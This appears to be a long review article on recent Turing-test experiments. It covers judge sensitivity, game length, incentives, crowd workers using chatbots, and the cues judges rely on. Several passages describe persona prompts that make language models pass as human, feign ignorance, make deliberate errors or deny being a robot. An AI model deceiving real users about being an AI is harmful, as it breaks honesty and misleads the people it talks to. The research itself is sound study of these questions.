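Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, judges picked the human only 27% of the time, which gives a d' of about −0.87. They detected a difference but usually mistook the model for the human, so reversing every verdict would have identified the human in 73% of games. AI21's players, with a d' of 0.87, separated people from bots about equally well, but they tended to label them correctly.

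Rahimov and colleagues objected to scores above 50% in response to the 2024 test, where judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. The objection doesn't apply to that test, because judges called real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 did worse than they did. It makes more sense for a side-by-side game, where a score above 50% means that judges picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person.

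Rahimov and colleagues criticise the side-by-side study on other grounds. Participants switched between judging and being a witness, and read the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused them. Judges met several machines in turn, so their experience of one may have misled them about the next. Judges became less accurate as they played more rounds, and Rahimov and colleagues think a good test would show the opposite. They also object that the study had no quiz to check that participants had understood and no bonus for correct answers.

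Confusion, boredom and carelessness among judges would normally push a win rate towards 50%, not past it. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 185 of 254 games, whereas guessing would have produced about 127 and only rarely more than about 150. The fall in accuracy as judges played more rounds doesn't explain the result either, because it was significant only among the online participants, and the undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 in 69% of games.

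A flaw that handicapped the human witnesses could push the rate above 50%. For example, they had no bonus for being convincing, and some may have made little effort. But GPT-4o and ELIZA played against people from the same two groups, under the same rules, and lost nearly four games in five, so the human witnesses were evidently convincing enough against a weak machine. Anyone who blames a general fault in the experiment would have to explain why it helped GPT-4.5 so much more than the others.

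Other set-ups have produced the same result. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), people read transcripts of Turing tests instead of asking the questions themselves. They did worse than chance overall, and they judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. In a 15-minute version, GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona from the side-by-side study. These results make a one-off mistake unlikely, but the same research group ran all the studies, so a flaw shared by its methods could still explain them.

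Jones and Bergen attribute the high score to judges' ideas of what a person is like, which a machine can match better than a real person does. Rahimov and colleagues would be right about a perfectly informed judge, who would never do worse than guessing in the long run. The judges in this study got no feedback after each round, so they had no way to discover that these ideas were misleading.

A win rate above 50% means that judges reacted to the machine differently than to people, but it doesn't place the machine outside the range of human behaviour. Jones and Bergen argue that people vary as well. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might regularly prefer the one with the livelier personality or the more natural way of writing. Someone who won 73% of such games, as GPT-4.5 did, would be just as distinguishable from other people, and nobody would conclude that this person wasn't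 human. A win rate above 50% also doesn't show that the machine is more like a typical person than the people it beat.

The contest would have been uneven even with careful judges. GPT-4.5 played a character that the researchers chose because it had done well with earlier judges, while the human witnesses had to be convincing without coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. GPT-4.5's win rate would then have fallen towards 50%, even with no change to the model.

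## Does a longer conversation expose the machine?

In the five-minute side-by-side games, a typical judge chose after reading only about four short replies from each witness. Some critics, including Sharon Temtsin and colleagues in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found machines passing. If so, judges with more time should do better, and signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much better.

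### How much should extra time help?

Suppose that each reply gives the judge a fresh impression of how machine-like the witness is. On average, a machine's replies seem more machine-like than a person's by an amount δ, measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that the random variation in one reply has nothing to do with the variation in the next. If the judge adds up the impressions from n replies, the totals for machines and people differ by nδ on average. The random variation in the totals grows more slowly, to √n standard deviations, because a reply that happens to seem too mechanical partly cancels out one that happens to seem too human. Dividing the difference by the variation gives

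d' = nδ/√n = δ√n

Sensitivity (d') therefore grows with the square root of the number of replies. Tripling the number of replies multiplies d' by √3, or about 1.7, and doubling d' takes four times as many replies.

How much extra time helps judges depends on how accurate they already are. If they pick the human in 77% of five-minute side-by-side games, tripling the length should raise that to about 90%. If they start at 60%, they should reach only about 67%. An experiment would need more than 700 games at each length to detect the smaller improvement reliably, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

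The same formula applies when judges are mistaken about what machines sound like. A negative d' also grows in magnitude with the square root of n, so if each reply slightly misleads the judges, a longer conversation should make them wrong more often.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen tested a longer game in the third experiment of their 2026 paper. They recruited 205 people through Prolific and analysed 396 side-by-side games. Each game lasted exactly 15 minutes because judges could no longer finish early. Participants played four rounds instead of eight, two as judge and two as witness. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games, so judges read about 11 replies from each witness.

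OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. They also tested Llama 3.1, with the same prompt, and ELIZA. They didn't test either language model without the persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%, so both language models passed.

The table compares only online participants, because the 15-minute study had no others. The overall five-minute figures also include undergraduates, who were better judges, so using those figures would make the extra time appear to have hardly any effect. ELIZA's overall win rate in the five-minute games was 23%, so its d' would rise only from about 1.05 to 1.36, and Llama's win rate would have stayed at 56%. The predictions use the square-root rule with 22 messages instead of eight, which multiplies d' by 1.66.

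| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Predicted, 15 minutes | Observed, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 73% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% | 87% | 59% |

ELIZA's d' rose from 0.85 to 1.36, close to the prediction. Llama's went from −0.53 to −0.20, which means that judges made fewer mistakes about it, when under the rule they should have made more. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted 73% and the observed 56%. Llama's later replies evidently didn't just repeat the misleading impression that the first few had made. Perhaps its slang convinces judges early on but becomes less convincing as the conversation continues.

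These comparisons rest on small numbers. ELIZA played 73 games at five minutes and 95 at 15, and Llama played 139 and 151. Neither machine's fall is statistically significant alone, but if length made no difference, two falls of this size would occur together only about 2% of the time. That calculation treats every game as independent, which isn't quite true because each judge played more than once. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two lengths at random. They recruited the second group later, and its members may have been more familiar with chatbots. The drop from 76% to 59% in the last row is even weaker evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too.

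Jones and Bergen conclude that their original findings are not an artefact of time pressure. This is fair insofar as judges given ten more minutes still couldn't pick out either language model, but it doesn't mean that time has no effect. Most likely, judges who had been mistaken about Llama became less mistaken and ended up close to guessing. Temtsin and colleagues similarly note that the machines passed by a narrower margin in the longer games, and ask what would happen if the games were longer still.

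In the five-minute games, judges could stop whenever they liked. Longer games went with more accurate verdicts against Llama but less accurate ones against ELIZA. The ELIZA result is probably due to judges who recognised it immediately and had no reason to continue, so that the long games were mostly those with puzzled judges. Similar selection could also distort the result for Llama. In the 15-minute games, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages had no detectable relationship with accuracy for any of the machines.

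### No time limit in Canterbury

Temtsin and colleagues removed the limit. They ran two sets of games at the University of Canterbury, one in which a computer imitated a human and one in which a man imitated a woman, as in Turing's original proposal. They dropped ten trials, eight because participants had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 games of each kind and 185 participants, none of whom played twice. They kept computer science and philosophy students out of the computer games because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines.

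The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and practised with a dummy chatbot beforehand. Each side had to wait for an answer before sending another message. The judge gave a verdict by sticking notes on the laptops, "COMPUTER" on one and "HUMAN" on the other.

Judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of the 37 games. The games took 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12. Only four ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all of them. In the man-woman games, judges correctly picked the woman 16 times out of 37, or 43%, which is not significantly different from guessing. The machine failed badly by Turing's criterion, since it fooled one judge while the men fooled 21.

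The man-woman games lasted 24 minutes on average, ten minutes longer than the games with the machine, and the judges still did no better than chance. People evidently talk longer when they can't decide, and the extra talk doesn't necessarily help them.

Temtsin and colleagues also tested whether the length of a game predicted a correct verdict, and found no significant effect after allowing for the type of game. But only one of the 37 games ended in a wrong verdict, so we can learn little about the machine from this result.

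### Why the two results differ

A time limit can't be the main reason why GPT-4 Turbo failed in Canterbury and GPT-5 passed online. The online games lasted 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average Canterbury game, and both used the side-by-side format. Yet judges were right 97% of the time in Canterbury and 41% of the time online.

The two machines had very different instructions. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to be a student at the university, choose a unisex name and answer in formal language in no more than two sentences. It also told the model to make frequent grammatical errors, leave out needless punctuation and deny being a robot if asked. Formal language full of mistakes is odd for a student chatting, and quite unlike the style of the terse, slangy 19-year-old that Jones and Bergen had selected because it fooled people. The prompt also included an instruction to pause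 before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the software delayed the messages, as it did in the online games, near-instant replies could have revealed the machine almost at once.

The judges also differed. In Canterbury, they came from the same university as the human witness and could ask about it. The only local facts in the model's prompt were the names of the university, the city and the country. The online judges and witnesses were strangers who might have had nothing in common.

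| Game | Time | Machine | Character | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, online | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | Slangy 19-year-old | 24% of 147 |
| Jones and Bergen, online | 15 minutes | GPT-5 | Slangy 19-year-old | 41% of 150 |
| Jones and Bergen, online | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4o | None | 75% of 71 |
| *A Rigorous Turing Test* | No limit, average 14 minutes | GPT-4 Turbo | Formal student | 97% of 37 |

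The scores in the table vary much more with the character the machine played than with the length of the conversation. Judges did slightly worse than chance against the slangy character even when they had 15 minutes, but they did well against GPT-4o without a character in only five minutes.

Length could still account for part of the Canterbury score. Undergraduates in San Diego, who resembled the Canterbury judges more than the online participants did, identified GPT-4o without a persona in 83% of five-minute games. If the square-root rule held, tripling the time would raise that to about 95%, close to the 97% that Temtsin and colleagues found. Their result is therefore roughly what one would expect if GPT-4 Turbo was as easy to spot as GPT-4o without a persona and the judges used their time well. A clumsy prompt that exposed the machine in the first few replies could also explain it.

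Restrepo Echavarría's ten sessions with ChatGPT-4 don't help to separate these explanations. Each lasted seven minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues complain that the published account doesn't make clear whether the judge held the two chats one after the other or at the same time. Judges were right in nine sessions. They said they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, a clue that depends more on the model's instructions than on the length of the conversation.

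Restrepo Echavarría calculated a probability of less than 1% for this result, nine correct answers in ten. The figure, 0.98%, is the probability of getting exactly nine right if the judges were guessing. Temtsin and colleagues misreport it as the probability that ChatGPT-4 passes the test. The result makes pure guessing unlikely, but it can't show that judges do better with seven minutes than with five, because nine out of ten is also compatible with the 79% overall detection rate for GPT-4o in the five-minute games.

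Among one-partner games, AI21's players had two minutes and a d' of 0.87, while judges in the 2024 test had five minutes with GPT-4 and a d' of only 0.34. The bots, instructions and players also differed, so this comparison doesn't show that shorter conversations make better judges. The untimed Finnish games used a different prompt again, and Rahimov and colleagues' enhanced test also changed the judges' incentives. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to different time limits with the same model, prompt and format. They could also ask for a provisional verdict every few minutes to see when judges change their minds.

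### Why extra minutes may add nothing

The square-root rule assumes that each reply brings independent evidence, but replies in a conversation are rarely independent. A person who writes stiffly tends to do so in every message. With more messages, the judge can gauge more precisely how stiff the witness is, but still can't tell from that whether the witness is a stiff person or a machine.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the random parts of any two replies from the same witness, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Then

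d' = δ√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

When ρ is 0, this is the square-root rule again. When ρ is 0.3 (an invented value, since nobody has measured it), going from four replies to 11 raises d' by only 14%, instead of 66%. However long the conversation lasts, d' never exceeds δ/√ρ, which is about 1.8 times its value after one reply. Under these conditions, a judge gets most of the available information in the first few minutes.

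A persona prompt probably makes the replies more alike, because it gives the machine a stable character. The judge therefore learns little from the tenth terse, slangy answer that wasn't clear from the first nine. A 15-minute chat is also far shorter than the text these models can process at once. At 300 characters each, 22 messages come to at most 6,600 characters, or two or three pages. ELIZA, by contrast, doesn't understand questions, so every new one is another chance for it to fail. That may be why its results followed the square-root rule and Llama's didn't.

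Judges also waste time. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, and more of it is unlikely to reveal much. Half of the five-minute games ended within 4.2 minutes, so many judges didn't use all the time they had. In the 15-minute games, some judges had presumably made up their minds long before the end and were filling time. Those conversations were also slower, with a median of about 1.5 messages a minute, compared with 1.9 in the five-minute games.

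Temtsin and colleagues raise another possibility, that a machine could "steal time" by writing long answers that leave the judge less time for questions. This can't have helped the terse 19-year-old character much, but it might help a more talkative one.

Extra time should help the judge more when each question builds on earlier answers. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which follow-up questions reveal whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". A judge with an hour could teach the witness an invented card game, play a few rounds, change one of the rules and come back to it later. Or the judge could ask for a detailed account of a job or a childhood home and cross-examine the witness on it. Each step would test something new, so the evidence would accumulate. Even so, a current model is far from certain to fail. People forget what they said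 half an hour ago and contradict themselves, so a judge who looks for perfect consistency might mistake the person for the machine.

### Two hours with each candidate

The best-known proposal for a very long test comes from a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

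Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation. All the candidates try to seem as human as possible, and they may invent their life stories.

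The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human, and when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The ranking is a useful safeguard because trusting judges could call all four candidates human but cannot rank them all first. It is also demanding for such a small panel. If the judges saw no difference and ranked the candidates at random, the computer would meet the second condition only 56% of the time. A session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

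Two hours per candidate is 16 times as long as a judge can spend on each witness in a 15-minute side-by-side game. If the square-root rule held over that range, d' would be four times as large, and a machine that judges spotted in 55% of the shorter games would be spotted in about 69% of the longer ones. If the machine's replies were correlated, the gain could be close to zero. No study has collected the data needed to choose between these forecasts. The Loebner Prize tried conversations of up to 25 minutes, but its chatbots were too weak for us to infer how a modern model would do over two hours.

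No session under the bet's rules appears to have taken place by early December 2026. In their May paper, Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more as future work, and suggested that these would better show how well models could sustain a deception. Kurzweil did not accept Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine one. The rules allow him or any member of the bet's organising committee to call a session early by paying for it or raising the money. Otherwise, the deciding session is due in 2029.

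## Do players' incentives change the result?

Extra time helps only if judges use it, and in most of these games they had little to gain from a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen's side-by-side study, for example, offered no bonus to judges or human witnesses. Flat pay is also common in studies of people making decisions with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 such studies, and 41 mentioned only a base payment. Players on public websites aren't paid. They are presumably curious about the answer, but some have more fun fooling their partner, like the people who posed as bots in AI21's game.

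Careless judges pull a machine's win rate towards 50%, and careless human witnesses can push it higher, so a bonus for judges alone would solve only part of the problem.

### A bonus for the judge and the witness

Rahimov and colleagues compared two tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the simple test, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a person or a machine. The partner was always a machine, though the judges didn't know this. They received a flat $0.50.

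In the enhanced test, judges chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human witness each received $0.50, plus another $0.50 if the judge told the two apart. A witness who posed as a machine would therefore probably have lost half their possible pay. Participants read instructions only for their own role, and a short quiz screened out those who had been inattentive.

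The machine in both tests was Llama 3.2 1B, a language model hundreds of times smaller than the Llama 3.1 model in Jones and Bergen's study. It played some games without a persona and others with one that called for sarcasm, typos, slang and the occasional change of mind.

| Machine | Identified in enhanced test | Identified in simple test | Expected in simple test if only the format mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
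| Without persona | 27 of 29 (93%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 69% |
| With persona | 22 of 31 (71%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 44% |

Judges did much better in the enhanced test, and both differences are statistically significant. (The paper's test statistics don't match its counts, but recalculating them leads to the same conclusion.) The samples are small, though, so the true rate behind the 71% could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 84%.

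The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus, because the format, the length and the screening all changed with it. Rahimov and colleagues themselves give much of the credit to the side-by-side format. In fact, the format alone could account for the whole difference. The conversion formula turns the enhanced scores into a d' of about 2.10 without the persona and 0.78 with it. In a one-partner game, the definitions of d' and c together give

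z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c

If the judges in the simple test had been exactly as perceptive as those in the enhanced test but had leaned towards answering "human" (c = 0.55), they would have identified the machine in 69% of games without the persona and 44% with it, which is almost exactly how they scored.

The simple test included no human partners, so nobody can check whether the judges had this bias. It would not be unusual, since the undergraduates who judged GPT-4o in a one-partner game had a c of about 0.65 and AI21's players had a c of about 0.18. With such small samples, the close match is partly luck, and the bonus may still have helped. To find out, researchers would have to offer the bonus to a random half of the pairs in the enhanced test.

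### When only the payment changes

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 1,000 people to judge whether each of 12 dating-site self-descriptions was written by a real user or by a version of GPT-3. Everyone received $1.40, and half were offered another $3 for getting at least nine right. The bonus made no difference. Those offered it were right 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. With about 6,000 judgements in each group, the study would probably have detected an improvement of three percentage points.

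The bonus was more than twice the base pay, but a moderate improvement in accuracy added little to a judge's expected earnings. Someone who guessed at random had about a 7% chance of earning the bonus, and someone who was right 60% of the time had about a 23% chance, a difference worth less than 50 cents on average. These judges also couldn't ask questions. With extra effort they could only reread a short profile, whereas a motivated judge in a live chat can think of better questions, so a bonus might still help in a conversation.

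Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, searched for earlier versions of the Turing test that paid judges for accuracy and found none. They then ran their own such test, in which judges read ten pairs of poems, each with one by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model, and tried to pick the human one. In the first study, which used poems by amateurs, judges were right 50.2% of the time. Köbis and Mossink concluded that detecting artificial text depends on ability, not incentives.

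The GPT-2 poetry experiments can't show whether payment affected judges' accuracy, because every judge had the same offer and there was no unpaid group. The offer was also small. The researchers drew one of the ten pairs at random and paid €0.50 if the judge had got it right, so a perfect judge earned only €0.25 more than someone who guessed could expect. In the second experiment, which used poems by famous writers, judges were right 53.7% of the time when the researchers had chosen GPT-2's best attempts and 65.5% when they had picked its poems at random. Both groups had the same offer, so the difference came from the poems.

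Money may have made judges better at estimating their own success. In the first study, they overestimated it. In the second, a correct estimate earned another €0.50, and their average estimate of 6.0 correct answers out of ten was very close to the true average of 5.9. But the first group estimated before the task and the second after it, which could also explain the improvement.

Results from related tasks are similar. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) found that financial incentives didn't help people detect deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters on a different judgement task from 67.3% to 68.9%, too little to rule out chance. In *ChatBench* (2025), people who answered maths questions with and without a chatbot did slightly better in a trial with a small bonus, with higher average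 scores in 19 of 27 comparisons. They also chatted a little longer, possibly because they were trying harder. However, the researchers worried that the money would tempt people to look up the answers.

A reward seems more promising when people can practise. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) studied an online game in which players saw a passage one sentence at a time. Each passage started with human writing and usually switched to machine-generated text at some point, which the player had to find. Players earned five points for choosing the correct sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early. The game revealed the answer after every round.

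The players were students in two sections of an AI course. One section received two points of extra credit for playing for 30 minutes, whatever their scores. The other could earn up to two points depending on their scores. Full credit required 500 game points, or about 240 rounds at the average score. Only this second section improved with practice. In that section, the correlation between experience and score was 0.42, compared with −0.06 in the section with guaranteed credit.

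But the second section also received a detailed guide to spotting machine-generated text, and reading the guide predicted high scores better than anything else in the exit survey. The credit may have helped mainly by motivating students to read the guide. It also led some students to cheat by always choosing the last sentence, which earned points without any effort, and Dugan and colleagues had to filter out their answers.

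### Two people looking for each other

The Turing Game gives people a shared goal instead of a payment. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues built it in Austria and reported the first results in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Two people and one machine talk in a group chat with no time limit. Each person is both judge and witness, and has one chance to say which of the other two players is the machine. The people win only if both identify the machine, so neither gains anything by posing as a bot. A leaderboard ranks players by their results.

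People won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. Both players had to be right to win, so blind guessing would have won only 25%. The published figures don't include how often a single player was right, but it must have been between 76% and 88% of the time. It would be 76% if the two players were always right or wrong together, and 88% if at least one was right in every game. Each player had to choose between a person and a machine, as in a side-by-side game. Judges in that game correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona 79% of the time, but GPT-4.5 with one only 27% of the time.

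However, a person gave up in about a quarter of all games. People won 48% of the total and machines won 15%, which leaves about 12% unaccounted for. If players tended to give up when they couldn't decide, the 76% overstates how well they did. If they got bored or had to leave, it may be about right.

It's also unclear how much of the players' success came from their motives. The bots played human characters, such as James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan, but they had to follow a conversation between two other people and decide when to join in. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet support a group discussion as well as a person can. The group format may therefore have helped even players who weren't trying very hard to spot the bots.

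The researchers also rescored the bots, giving more weight to games between strong players. The win rate of one bot, AllTalker, fell from 25% to 12%. This suggests that skilled judges are harder to fool, but part of the fall may be automatic, because the players who count as strong are those who have already won many games against bots.

### Human witnesses who make no effort

Even a keen judge depends on the human witness to seem human, and people can apparently seem more human when they have a reason to. In an experiment on AI-assisted writing, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), only some writers received a warning about AI detection. Judges then compared one text from each group and picked the warned writer as the human in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small, but a game that gives witnesses no reason to be recognised as human may not show it.

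Paid witnesses may also try to do as little work as possible. Rahimov and colleagues admit that, despite the quiz, some participants tried to get the money without really taking part, and that pay may have encouraged guessing. More seriously, a witness might let a chatbot write the answers. The judge would then be comparing two machines, and the researchers would record one of them as a person.

Survey researchers already have participants who seem to use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, the platform that Jones and Bergen used, and 84% on Mechanical Turk, which Rahimov and colleagues used. These are only suspicions, and some of those participants may have used a chatbot just to polish their own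 wording. But every participant had an approval rating above 98% for earlier work, so a good record on the platform is little protection. Comprehension quizzes don't help much either, because chatbots answer them well.

Earlier estimates of language model use among crowd workers also differed by platform and task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise medical abstracts. A few weeks later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of summaries on Prolific were machine-written.

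People may behave differently in a live chat, where typing a short reply is often quicker than copying messages to and from a chatbot. The results of the enhanced test suggest that few of its witnesses used one. If 84% of them had, and the judges had to guess in those games, judges who were right in every other game would have been right only 58% of the time overall. The actual judges were right 93% of the time against the machine without a persona. This isn't conclusive, though, because a judge might have noticed that one partner was much cleverer than the tiny Llama model and picked it as the human, without realising that its replies came from a better chatbot.

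Witnesses who use chatbots could also push a machine's win rate above 50%, because an ordinary chatbot's answers would probably seem less human than those of a machine with a slangy persona. But this can't explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 76% among Jones and Bergen's online participants. Even if a third of the human witnesses had used a chatbot and lost every time, GPT-4.5 would still have won 64% of its other games. If 8% had done so, it would have won 74%.

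Researchers can ask witnesses not to use AI, but it is hard to tell how much this helps. Xu and Malkin found no suspected chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked, and four suspected cases among 50 who weren't, but the difference could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which would show whether a witness typed a message or pasted it. Bonuses might also help detect AI use. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), promising language models money had no significant effect on their accuracy at puzzles, so if a bonus doesn't change a group's answers at all, some of them may have come from machines. But the Jakesch experiment shows that people don't always respond to a bonus either.

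## Which clues do people rely on, and which work?

Even judges who try hard can look for the wrong clues. Many that people trust, such as spelling mistakes, slang and rudeness, are easy for a machine to copy. In a recent Finnish test, one of these clues pointed to the machine far more often than to the person.

### Spelling, manners and TikTok dances

Jannai and colleagues searched the chats from *Human or Not?* for common tactics and topics, then checked how often the players who used them guessed correctly. The table adds d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias) where both success rates are available. A positive c means players leaned towards answering "human".

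| What the player did | Bots spotted | People recognised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all games | 60% | 73% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Commented on spelling | 54.7% | not given | | |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Raised social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Raised geopolitical conflicts | 68% | not given | | |

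Very polite players spotted barely half of the bots, but they recognised more people than the average player did. Their d' was slightly above average, and they answered "human" more readily. The same is true of players who asked about social media trends, such as TikTok dances. Jannai and colleagues think that almost any reply on that subject seems human, whether a person or a bot writes it. Rude players did better with both kinds of partner, so they were better at telling people from bots.

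All these figures are correlations. Players chose whether to be rude or talk about wars, and the rude ones may have been more experienced or more willing to provoke a partner. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players who commented on spelling had noticed a mistake and taken it as a sign of a person. But AI21 told only some of its bots to make mistakes, so the 54.7% may partly reflect how convincing those bots were in other ways.

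The 68% for geopolitical conflicts comes from about 2,500 chats, which is few for this game but far too many for luck to explain a gap of eight points. The bots may not have known enough about current conflicts, or the subject may have been too subtle for them. More personal subjects hardly helped players, who spotted the bot in almost exactly the usual 60% of 650,000 chats about relationships and 400,000 about opinions and preferences. AI21 had given its bots life stories, so they had answers ready.

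Rudeness made both people and bots seem more human. Partners called rude people human 86.7% of the time, about 14 points above the 73% average for people, and very polite people 69.2% of the time. Players called vulgar bots human in about 48% of games, instead of 40%. Rudeness was still a better sign of a person than of a bot, but a judge who relied on it would often have been fooled.

Some players tried to prove they were human by mentioning the game's background colour or the time left on the clock, details that shouldn't be available to a program that receives only text. This stops working if the machine's instructions describe the screen, as they did in Jones and Bergen's later side-by-side games.

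### What judges asked in the side-by-side games

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions in their five-minute games into categories, and some games fell into several. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather or the screen, in 13%. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined, such as chess problems and sums.

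The judges gave similar reasons for their verdicts. They mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many could give only a gut feeling.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that language models have learned from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which they can imitate. A person who has only a few seconds to describe such a feeling may well write something duller.

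Ignorance turned out to be one of the better signs that a witness was human. One judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". A language model can give sensible answers about tax law, medieval poetry and football in the same conversation, while a person can usually manage only some of these. To pass as human, the model has to hide most of its knowledge and appear ignorant of things a person might plausibly not know. A witness who has never heard of a local bus route is more believable than one who has never heard of football. Turing's sample witness hid its ability in the same way, by taking thirty seconds to get a sum wrong.

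The persona prompt made this disguise easier because its character claimed to know little. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing knowledge. Ignorance was probably most useful as a clue against models with no persona to limit their answers.

Judges were also more accurate when their reason was how the witness handled questions, for example by always answering with another question. That describes ELIZA well, so the games with ELIZA may account for some of this accuracy. Some reasons may also be linked to accuracy only because good judges tend to give them. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and maths than the online participants did, but this doesn't explain their higher accuracy, because they also did better with all but one of the other types of question.

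Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed rude, which shows how much their guesses depend on what they expect of a machine. ELIZA's stock replies often ignore a question or turn it round. To somebody used to ChatGPT, which is nearly always polite and helpful, this can look like a bored or sarcastic person. One judge wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." That makes sense if every AI behaves like a modern assistant. Jones and Bergen point out that a machine can seem more human by defying the judge's idea of an AI as well as by matching the judge's idea of a person.

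### A Finnish test with a prompt written by the machine

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to be harder for a machine to fool than American ones. Language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so many should know how it writes. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns. The researchers preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the machine more often than chance.

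The test ran online in May 2026. Of the 66 people who registered, 83% said they used language models at least monthly, and 36 completed a game. Each player was judge and witness at the same time, on the same screen, questioning one person and answering another. In each round, the judge wrote a question, received one answer from the person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation.

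The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. But the median judge asked only five questions, so most judges saw little more of each witness than those in the five-minute games did.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and sometimes changes their mind. It also said to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. This partly answers the complaint that the credit for a pass belongs to the prompt's author, because the ideas about what would seem human came from the model. But the researchers still had to ask for the prompt, and they added one rule of their own. For each answer, the software told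 the model to write about as much as the human witness had, so judges couldn't go by length.

To score the verdicts, Segersven and Henttonen used the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong and about 0 if judges are guessing. A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided, whether or not it was right. The final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Over all 178 rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, for a ratio of −0.02.

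The machine passed because the final ratio was not significantly different from zero, but with only 36 games, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. If no verdicts were undecided, 0.36 would mean judges were right 68% of the time. There was also no weak machine like ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. We therefore can't rule out from the final ratio alone that the judges were guessing, but the reasons they gave show that they weren't.

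| What the judge went by | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and experiences | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Senses and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

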